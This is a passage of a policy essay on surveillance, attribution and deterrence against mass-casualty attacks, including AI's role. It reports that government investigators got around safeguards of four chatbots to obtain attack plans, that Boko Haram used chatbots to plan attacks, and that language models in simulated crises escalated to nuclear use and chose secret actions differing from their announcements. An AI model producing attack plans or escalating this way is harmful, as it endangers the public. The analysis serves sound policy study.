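The best-known argument for going much further comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. If it had taken only glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks that even in an optimistic scenario many cities would have been destroyed and people would have fled the rest.

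Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

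Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Governments can try to keep a dangerous discovery secret, but other scientists will probably make it again. They can restrict the materials, but not if these are already widely available. Deterrence fails because the apocalyptic residual would attack even if police were certain to catch every culprit. In the inequality, these are people whose C and R are both close to zero. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

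Changing people's minds would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to devastate civilisation, would cut the risk from technologies that make this possible by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take. It might take one person with an engineered virus, or a thousand people who each destroy a city. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one and a thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is a tenth of that range, so it averts disaster in about 10% of cases. If the range runs from one to a million, the figure is 5%.

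The remaining option is policing good enough to stop people who can't be deterred. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies the wearer's activity and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

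Every country would need something similar, because a pandemic that starts in one unwatched country can kill people everywhere. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need strong global governance, both to make reluctant states police their citizens and to stop states from using such weapons themselves. He notes that a dominant enough superpower could in theory impose this on everyone else. He also thinks that without such governance, better surveillance at home might make wars between states more likely, since modern states have used control over their populations to conscript soldiers and raise taxes for war.

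### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom worries that this system could enable tyranny. A government could use it to find every dissident, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, he suggests building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", where a would-be tyrant only has to turn the system on.

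The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression could also produce more people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the rise in republican attacks after internment in Northern Ireland also supports his argument. By Bostrom's arithmetic, though, the risk would rise by only about 5% or 10% if surveillance doubled the apocalyptic residual, and an effective system would more than make up for that. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against surveillance that is harsh but still misses plots.

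The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons fit his view, but they happened in the 1990s, when the group couldn't ask an AI model why an experiment had gone wrong. CSIS reports that recent assessments find advanced models increasingly outperforming highly trained experts at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, though it also stresses that making a working weapon takes much more than good advice.

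Some options are less intrusive. Ćirković wants researchers to identify dangerous technologies in advance so that they can avoid developing them. Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer monitoring of companies that make DNA to order. He rightly warns that these cover only some dangers and may not last. But a narrow measure that protects against engineered pandemics would deal with one of the most worrying cases without filming everyone at home.

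### Why accurate systems still accuse the innocent

Even an honest government would have trouble running a system that screens everyone. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, and its system flags 99% of them and only 0.1% of innocent people, which would be extraordinarily accurate for a prediction about human behaviour. The system would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a plotter.

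Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This system's ratio would be ten times worse, at a thousand to one. Checking 100,000 flagged people at 20 hours per case would keep more than a thousand investigators busy for a year. If the system screened everyone again each month and made new mistakes, the investigators would keep getting new cases.

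If the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million, it flags about 100 innocent people along with the 99 plotters, so about half of those flagged are plotters. Investigators could look into all 200 or so in a few weeks.

One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it clears all but about 100 of the 100,000 innocent people and still catches 98 of the plotters. But tests that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Both will flag a chemistry teacher who buys odd materials and reads about poisons. Human reviewers may also help less than hoped, because people tend to defer to a computer's judgement. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* warns that this tendency can turn an investigator's hunch into an apparent match.

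Starting with a smaller, more suspicious group helps much more. Suppose 5 out of 5,000 tips in a day concern real plotters. The original system, with its 0.1% rate of false alarms, would flag all 5 on most days and about 5 innocent people, so about half its alarms would be right. The FBI's tip line and the INTERPOL operation both have this advantage, because the tip line starts with something a member of the public has noticed and the operation starts with faces a jihadist group has published. Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would screen a whole population.

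These examples also assume that someone knows the system's accuracy. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking people the system has flagged. They would need many known plotters to measure the detection rate, but there have been very few serious attempts at mass destruction. A system trained on ordinary bombers might be bad at recognising a biologist who is quietly planning an attack.

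False alarms matter less when the response is mild. Refusing to sell someone a piece of laboratory equipment, or sending an officer to ask about it, does far less harm to an innocent person than arresting them. Bostrom mentions a similar option for suspects against whom the evidence is weak, which is to keep them away from dangerous materials instead of jailing them.

Conversation with an AI might be another mild response. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That is a serious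 problem for a government that wants suspicious people to trust it. Most of this research concerns ordinary people and ordinary disagreements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for instance, includes arguments about police surveillance and the taxation of private schools. Researchers have rarely tested AI dialogue on committed extremists, who may refuse to talk to a government chatbot or whose friends may talk them back into their beliefs. Extremists can also build their own chatbots to recruit people.

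### The burden of perfection

A state can be very likely to stop any given plot and still be likely to miss one eventually. Suppose 100 groups plan catastrophic attacks over some period, and the state has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

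Real plots aren't fully independent, and the state's failures to stop them may share a cause, such as a method of communication it can't read. In that case, the state is more likely to stop every plot than if its failures were independent, but when it does fail, several attacks may succeed at once.

States can survive missing some ordinary terrorist plots. In October 2025, the same month that MI5's head announced the 19 disrupted plots, two people died in an attack on a Manchester synagogue that CNN's Nick Paton Walsh describes as linked to the Islamic State. The attack was terrible for the victims and their community, but the country could investigate it and try to do better. If one missed plot could kill a billion people, there might be no chance to learn from it. Bostrom's hypothesis would therefore require a far better record than stopping nearly all bombings.

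### When surveillance also deters

Prevention becomes easier if surveillance also deters people from plotting. If the threat of discovery led 90 of the 100 groups to give up, the state would have to stop only ten, and at 99% reliability it would have a 90% chance of stopping them all. The ten that went ahead would probably be the most careful and so the hardest to catch. Even if reliability against them fell to 95%, the chance of stopping them all would be 60%, still much better than the 37% chance of stopping all 100 groups at 99% reliability.

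A high chance of discovery might deter some fanatics. The group in the earlier example that didn't fear punishment, but placed a small value on refraining, would attack only if its chance of success was above 1.5%. A 99% chance of discovery leaves it with at most a 1% chance of success, so it would hold back.

Secret surveillance doesn't deter plotters, but the more they know about a system, the better they can avoid it. Surveillance can still hamper a group that avoids it. Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, had no telephone or internet connection, and he relied on couriers for messages. This helped him hide for years but made running al-Qaida slow and difficult. American intelligence officers eventually found him by following a courier, and the missing phone line made such a large house look more suspicious.

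Plotters who use AI can adapt to monitoring more easily. Indian investigators say that a man accused over a 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager who had allegedly used AI to plan a school attack, according to the ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. A company that runs a chatbot can keep records of such conversations and report them. Careful plotters who know this can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company sees what they type. In May 2026 the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 models that generate text, though many are surely useless for planning an attack.

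A state can partly get around this by publishing its results while hiding its methods. Would-be attackers can infer from MI5's figure of 19 disrupted plots that they may well get caught, though they can't tell how likely that is, because nobody outside the agency knows how many plots there were. A government could also exaggerate its abilities, since deterrence depends on what plotters believe, but one spectacular attack could expose the bluff.

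### Chilling effects and mission creep

Surveillance also changes how law-abiding people behave. Bostrom worries that people who think everything they do is on record would become guarded and bland. There is some evidence for this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading them was legal. Besides harming free thought, this fear could make surveillance less effective, because tips are among the best data police have and people who distrust the police may stop sending them.

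The fear won't affect everyone equally. If the system's 100,000 false alarms were spread over the whole population, each innocent person would have a one in a thousand chance of being flagged, but if they all fell on a minority of a million people, the chance would be one in ten. Members of that minority could reasonably conclude that the state will come after them whatever they do, which raises qr among the people whose cooperation the police may need most.

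Mission creep, the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, is hard to prevent because each new use requires so little change. Bostrom's case for the Panopticon partly depends on such expansion. He argues that the system would probably save money overall because police could also use it against ordinary crime. Once police use it that way, a government needs only a new law or list of targets to use it against protesters.

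In early 2025 the United States reportedly began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. Privacy International discusses this programme, known as "Catch and Revoke", as part of a wider growth in data collection. Stopping terrorism is a legitimate aim, but holding an opinion about Hamas is very different from planning an attack. CSIS points out that governments may accept weaker evidence against foreigners entering the country than in criminal cases against citizens, which makes foreigners an easy group to start with.

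Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces hidden where possible. This might stop one corrupt official or agency from misusing the system, but it probably would not stop a government that controlled all the bodies. Such a government could also use the system to entrench itself.

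Existing safeguards are much weaker. Privacy International says British intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules on AI. When the FBI disclosed nine high-impact uses of AI in January 2026, it had completed none of the required risk management for them, and its parent department then missed the April deadline for completing it, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI has an internal board that reviews each use, but an internal board can't do the job of the independent bodies Bostrom has in mind.

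## Identifying attackers and making retaliation credible

When surveillance misses a plot, the state can still identify and punish the people behind the attack, and people who expect this may decide not to attack. For this to work, the state has to trace the attack, convince others that it has the right culprit, find something the culprit values, and carry out the punishment. It also has to spare people who don't attack.

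The first four steps determine qa, the chance of punishment after attacking. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of tracing an attack, a 75% chance of then convincing its allies and its own public, a 90% chance of being able to reach something the attacker values, and a 50% chance that its leaders retaliate. Then qa is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27%. AI can do a lot to improve tracing, but even tracing every attack would raise qa only to about 34%. Raising the chance that leaders retaliate to 90% instead would bring qa to 49%, but AI can do much less to change their willingness to act.

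### Tracing an engineered disease

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent scientist who later received a $5.8 million settlement. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in an army laboratory, and in 2008 they concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked there, had acted alone. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

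An engineered organism may be easier to trace, because its designer makes many small decisions, such as which standard parts to use and how to join them. Laboratories have habits in how they make these decisions, and a machine-learning model can learn them from DNA whose makers are known. Most research on this method uses plasmids, small DNA molecules that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a plasmid repository, holds tens of thousands of them, labelled with the laboratory that made them.

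The models improved quickly. The first deep-learning attempt, in 2018, identified the right laboratory 48% of the time, according to *Identifying widespread and recurrent variants of genetic parts*, and a 2020 model reached 70%. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition later in 2020 in which 299 teams tried to match plasmids to 1,313 laboratories and a single category that grouped the small ones. The winning team got 81.9% right.

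Even that team was wrong nearly one time in five, which is far too often to justify bombing anyone. Its model was better at narrowing a search, with the right laboratory among its top ten guesses in 94.9% of cases. Crook and colleagues combined the four prizewinning models and could cut the 1,314 candidate laboratories to 177 while still including the right one 99% of the time. A tool like this can clear most innocent laboratories, which also helps deterrence by lowering qr.

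The models were much worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. For three of the four prizewinners, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 23.5 percentage points, so a minister could not take a stated confidence of 90% at face value.

Later work has made the method more flexible. In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, Camargo and Soares (2021) used only a tenth of the sequences and still ranked the right laboratory in the top ten 76% of the time. That is encouraging because investigators may have few samples from a secretive laboratory. *PlasmidGPT* (2026) describes a language model trained on 153,208 plasmids that achieves state-of-the-art results on the same task.

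The task is still much easier than a real investigation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes that very few engineered pathogen genomes are public, and that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are missing from collections like Addgene. A model can only name a laboratory that was in its training data. If a dozen people engineered a virus in a rented room, the model might assign it to the catch-all category or name an innocent laboratory with similar methods.

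One partial solution is to identify the country instead of the laboratory, on the theory that secret laboratories work much like registered ones nearby. In a 2020 study, researchers at MIT correctly identified which of 33 countries a plasmid came from more than 75% of the time. This might help against a government's weapons programme but would be less useful against scientists who had trained abroad.

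Attackers can also hide the genetic signs of engineering or fake them to frame another laboratory. Investigators therefore have to check genetic evidence against other evidence, such as where the outbreak began and what intelligence agencies know.

AI design tools may make attackers even harder to identify, because a sequence written by a model may show patterns typical of the model more than those of the user. Developers could add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. In *Securing the Language of Life*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) create one by choosing between stretches of DNA that cells read in the same way, and one version of their watermark carries over into the proteins made from the DNA. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) tests another method on two models. Its detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model,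 even with one letter changed, added or removed.

A watermark shows which model produced an output, but investigators would still need the developer's records to find the user. People who run a model on their own computer can often turn the watermark off, so these methods would catch careless attackers more often than careful ones.

### Nuclear and cyber attacks

After a nuclear explosion, scientists can analyse the debris for clues about the bomb's fuel and design. They need samples to compare it with, but governments guard these closely, so sharing more samples would probably help more than better AI. Investigators would begin with a short list of possible sources, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and few others hold much of the material needed to make them.

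Cyberattacks have far more suspects, and attackers can use other people's computers and tools. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, Russian military hackers disabled the organisers' computers with software they had built to look North Korean. Security researchers spotted the forgery within weeks. The United States charged six Russian officers in 2020 but couldn't arrest them because they were in Russia.

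By 2026, AI companies had become another source of evidence, because hackers who use a company's model leave records of their requests. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. In September 2026 it announced that it had stopped an Iran-linked user gathering information on the US Navy. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the user had used Claude to help build software for tracking naval positions from public data and to research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment.

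Outsiders can't easily check these findings because the company holds the records, and hackers can avoid leaving such records by running a model themselves. AI also makes it easier to forge evidence, since a model can imitate another group's code. And an AI agent might break into a system without anyone telling it to, in which case finding its owner doesn't establish who, if anyone, decided to attack.

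### Why sponsors have more to fear than lone attackers

The best argument that attribution already deters some catastrophic attacks comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they studied a decade of terrorist attacks and found that the group responsible was identified in 97% of those that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally.

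They argue that tracing the group to its sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. Among those countries, they count only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would therefore run nearly the same risk of retaliation as one that used the bomb itself.

The data come from ordinary attacks, which groups often want credit for. A government planning nuclear terrorism would hide its role more carefully, perhaps by choosing a group it had never worked with. But the victim would also investigate much harder than after a car bomb, and the sponsor's survival would depend on the silence of people it doesn't control.

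Even a modest chance of being caught can deter a government from sponsoring an attack. Suppose the attack is certain to succeed and is worth 100 to the government, which would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 30% if it attacks and 10% if it doesn't, attacking raises its expected loss by (0.3 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 200, twice what the attack is worth. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a lone attacker who doesn't mind dying, even if the police are certain to identify him.

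This is a problem if AI makes sponsors less necessary. Terrorists who want a nuclear bomb still have to get the material, usually from a state. A small group that wants a pathogen might need only a laboratory, some training and advice from a model. CSIS considers radicalised individuals and small cells the most persistent threat in the United States, although it also thinks that biological weapons would remain very hard for them to make. An engineered disease might spread for weeks before anyone noticed it, and scientists are still arguing about where COVID-19 came from.

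Attribution can still deter people around a lone attacker, such as a company that sells DNA without checking its customers. AI could help by tracing payments and locating assets, so that the state can punish a supplier or financier without harming bystanders. Governments still have to decide whom they may fairly punish. Israel's punitive house demolitions show the danger of punishing too widely, because they harmed families who might have known nothing about the attacks.

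Careless states are harder to deal with. Suppose thieves steal a pathogen from a government laboratory. If that government expects the same punishment as a deliberate sponsor, it has a reason to hide the theft, even though an early warning could save lives. A deterrer may do better by threatening governments that conceal a theft and promising lighter punishment to those that report it.

### Convincing everyone else

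In 1986 a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. American intelligence had intercepted Libyan messages about the attack, and President Reagan described them publicly to justify bombing Libya. This strengthened his case but also revealed to Libya that the Americans were reading its messages. The American air strikes did not end Libyan terrorism. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people, and Libya later accepted responsibility.

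AI could make this trade-off worse. If a state's best evidence comes from a secret system, letting others inspect the system would help future attackers evade it. Even if the state allows inspection, the inspectors may not be able to tell how the system reached its answer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of a model that identifies a laboratory as the source because of a DNA sequence that looks unique but comes from contamination found in many laboratories. It recommends tools such as PlasmidHawk, which shows the pieces of DNA behind each match and is nearly as accurate as the best opaque models.

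Openness won't persuade everyone. A government with something to hide will deny the finding, and its allies may support the denial because it suits them. An international team of scientists that could test the samples itself would probably convince more neutral countries than a better model would, but governments would have to set up the team and let it in.

Time pressure also leads people to name the wrong culprit. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, people online wrongly accused Sunil Tripathi, a student, and the claim spread to established news media. CSIS expects extremists to use AI-generated images and videos to add to such confusion, and they may claim attacks they didn't commit. That would be particularly dangerous if a group wanted two of its enemies to fight each other.

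### Threats that are costly to carry out

A state can know who attacked it and still do very little. In 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found evidence that Iran had been involved, but President Clinton never ordered a military strike. The evidence took years to collect, and by then Iran had a new president and Washington hoped to improve relations with him.

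Schelling saw making retaliation credible as the central difficulty with threats. A threat is meant to prevent an attack, so once the attack has happened, the threat has failed and carrying it out may only add to the damage. Suppose retaliation would do a state 50 units of harm, through lost soldiers and the risk of a wider war, and 20 units of good, through a tougher reputation. Retaliating would leave the state 30 units worse off. An attacker who can work this out won't believe the threat, even if the state is far stronger.

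One remedy is to make backing down difficult. The Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling argued that a government whose soldiers had died there could hardly have stayed out of the war. A public promise can also make it harder to back down. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. If he had done nothing after a transfer, other American promises would have become less credible.

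Schelling also described the threat that leaves something to chance. An adversary might not believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war on purpose, but the government can make an accidental one more likely, for example by moving forces close together in a crisis. The adversary then has a reason to back down even if it thinks nobody wants the war.

Automatic retaliation removes the choice of whether to strike back. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world if an enemy crossed a certain line. The Soviet Union built a milder version called Perimeter, which could help launch its missiles if an attack had killed its leaders, though it apparently kept people involved. In survey experiments on British politicians and members of the public, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) found that automated nuclear threats can be more believable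 than threats that leave the decision to people.

Automatic threats of retaliation are more believable because nobody can call them off, but that also makes mistakes more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A fully automatic system acting on that report would have started a nuclear war. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 39%.

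Automatic retaliation makes even less sense against terrorists. A nuclear-armed state may fear that an enemy's first strike will destroy its weapons or kill its leaders, so it has some reason to prepare for a very quick response. A terrorist attack is unlikely to do either, so the victim can spend months finding out who was responsible and still retaliate. If it retaliated automatically, it would give up the chance to correct a mistake in return for speed it doesn't need.

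### Language models in simulated crises

Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it fire missiles by itself, so it matters what current models recommend. Researchers have tested this by having models play the leaders of imaginary countries. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

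In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, such as a dispute over resources or the fear of a first strike. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

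In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The table gives the share of games in which each model went at least that far.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
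| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Payne could observe what followed 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. For moves that involved at least tactical use, this fell to 18%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against the other models, because they learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it used the weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Its losses without a deadline fit the inequality, since an opponent that expects no punishment either way has no reason to stop.

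Payne also concludes that believable threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Both sides also found each other credible when GPT-5.2 played against itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without any nuclear use. Credibility alone therefore explains rather little, and what each side believes the other will do matters more.

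The simulation also had accidents, in which the software replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had the accident was told about it, so the escalation looked deliberate to its opponent. Gemini chose to start an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 started two, both by accident after it had chosen a less extreme move, which in one case was only a final warning.

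These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. A model loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed, whereas fear seems to have helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne's games also ended with a winner and a loser, so the models had less reason to settle than real governments do. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

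They also don't show how officials would use a model's advice. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, found that language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Researchers are now testing a wider range of decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

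The simulations do show that a model can behave cautiously in one setting and very aggressively in another, so passing a test in peacetime conditions is not enough. As Payne says, nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more immediate danger is that people will act on false information from a model.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen reported that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), that the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship.

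An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and Schuler notes that this familiar format apparently made the mistake look like reliable intelligence.

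Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Nobody can know whether boarding it would have led to war or only to an angry diplomatic dispute.

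If the sources are right, troops nearly boarded the ship even though the crew had not done what the Americans suspected. Refraining from smuggling nuclear components gave the crew no protection, so a mistake like this raises qr. If the troops had boarded, other shipowners and the Chinese government would have had to consider whether the same thing could happen to them. Beijing would also have had trouble telling whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or invented an excuse. Payne's models had the same problem when an opponent's accident looked deliberate.

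A false accusation can also lower qa, since the guilty may escape while the state pursues someone else. This happened during the anthrax investigation, when the FBI spent years investigating Hatfill. A false accusation can also make people slower to believe the next one, even if it is true.

On February 28, 2026, in the same war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played a part in the strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that President Trump tried to blame Iran, but that American investigators were expected to blame old targeting information. A government that has wrongly blamed an enemy for its own missile will find it harder to convince others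 when it correctly identifies an attacker.

The military could make mistakes like the one about the ship less likely by labelling AI-generated findings and having a second analyst check the original evidence. But its rules vary across the organisation, and it is adopting AI fast. A memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes a plan to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. If one in a million of them made a mistake this serious each year, there would be three such mistakes a year.

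Careful checking takes time and lets some guilty people go, but it can make the threat more effective. Suppose a state punishes 60% of attackers and 10% of people who refrain, so the gap between qa and qr is 0.5. A second check might reduce these figures to 55% and 1%. The gap would then be 0.54, so the threat would deter more even though more attackers escaped punishment. The delay may let a ship sail out of reach while analysts check its cargo, but a state tracing an attack that has already happened can usually wait.

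## Making attacks fail and keeping the means out of reach

An attacker who expects to die and doesn't fear retaliation usually still wants the attack to succeed. Deterrence by denial may therefore stop him, because it lowers his chance of success rather than threatening punishment.

Terrorist groups seem to care a lot about failure. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and argues that groups keep using them because they are reliable. A new weapon that doesn't work wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. A group that expects an engineered disease to fail will probably go on using guns, which is terrible for the victims but much better than a pandemic.

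### Where denial stops working

Denial fails against people who value the attempt itself. A would-be martyr may believe that God will reward him for trying, and a nihilist may mainly want attention. Suppose the attempt is worth A to someone whether or not it succeeds, and punishment means nothing to him. He attacks when

p·B + A > R

If refraining is worth 15 to a fanatic and the attempt alone is worth 20, he attacks even when he knows he has no chance. The state can still stop him or limit the harm, but it can't deter him by showing that he will fail.

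Attackers can also switch targets. An attacker might value destroying an embassy at 100, bombing a market at 40, and refraining at 15. If he has a 30% chance of succeeding at the embassy and a 60% chance at the market, he prefers the embassy, because 30 is more than 24. If new guards cut his chance at the embassy to 5%, he attacks the market instead, because 24 is still more than the 15 he gets from refraining. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found this kind of switching in a 1993 study. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose.

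Attackers gain less from switching targets when a defence works against a weapon everywhere. Guards at an embassy don't protect a market across town, but a vaccine that reaches everyone leaves no easy place to release that disease. Attackers might still try a different disease or go back to guns.

### What attackers get from AI

AI can also raise an attacker's chance of success. The best evidence comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions used American and Chinese chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and review what had gone wrong. They set up special units to question the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders, and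 foreign jihadists trained some of the users.

A former commander recalled one of these training sessions, held in 2023 or 2024, where dozens of members sat around a big screen (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The group therefore started with models much weaker than those of late 2026.

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, AI weakens a natural form of denial. Groups avoid new weapons partly because learning to use them is dangerous, and good advice makes learning safer.

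Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's attacks, and she does not claim that it made any of them possible. Former fighters may also misremember or exaggerate. The uses of AI they described were all conventional, though some of the fighters were open to using mass-casualty weapons.

An American government test points the same way. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours each after the investigators used common techniques to get around the safeguards. The information wasn't new, but putting it together might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The plans were for conventional attacks, so the test provides little evidence about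 weapons that could kill millions.

### Gradual change or cheap catastrophe

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Untrained attackers panic and make mistakes, and a chatbot can't give them trusted colleagues or experience. Most groups also have supporters whom a pandemic would kill. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) likewise stresses that AI will make mediocre attackers competent. He expects attacks with partly autonomous drones within a few years and recommends that likely targets install physical barriers and electronic countermeasures. He discloses that his company sells safety tools to AI developers.

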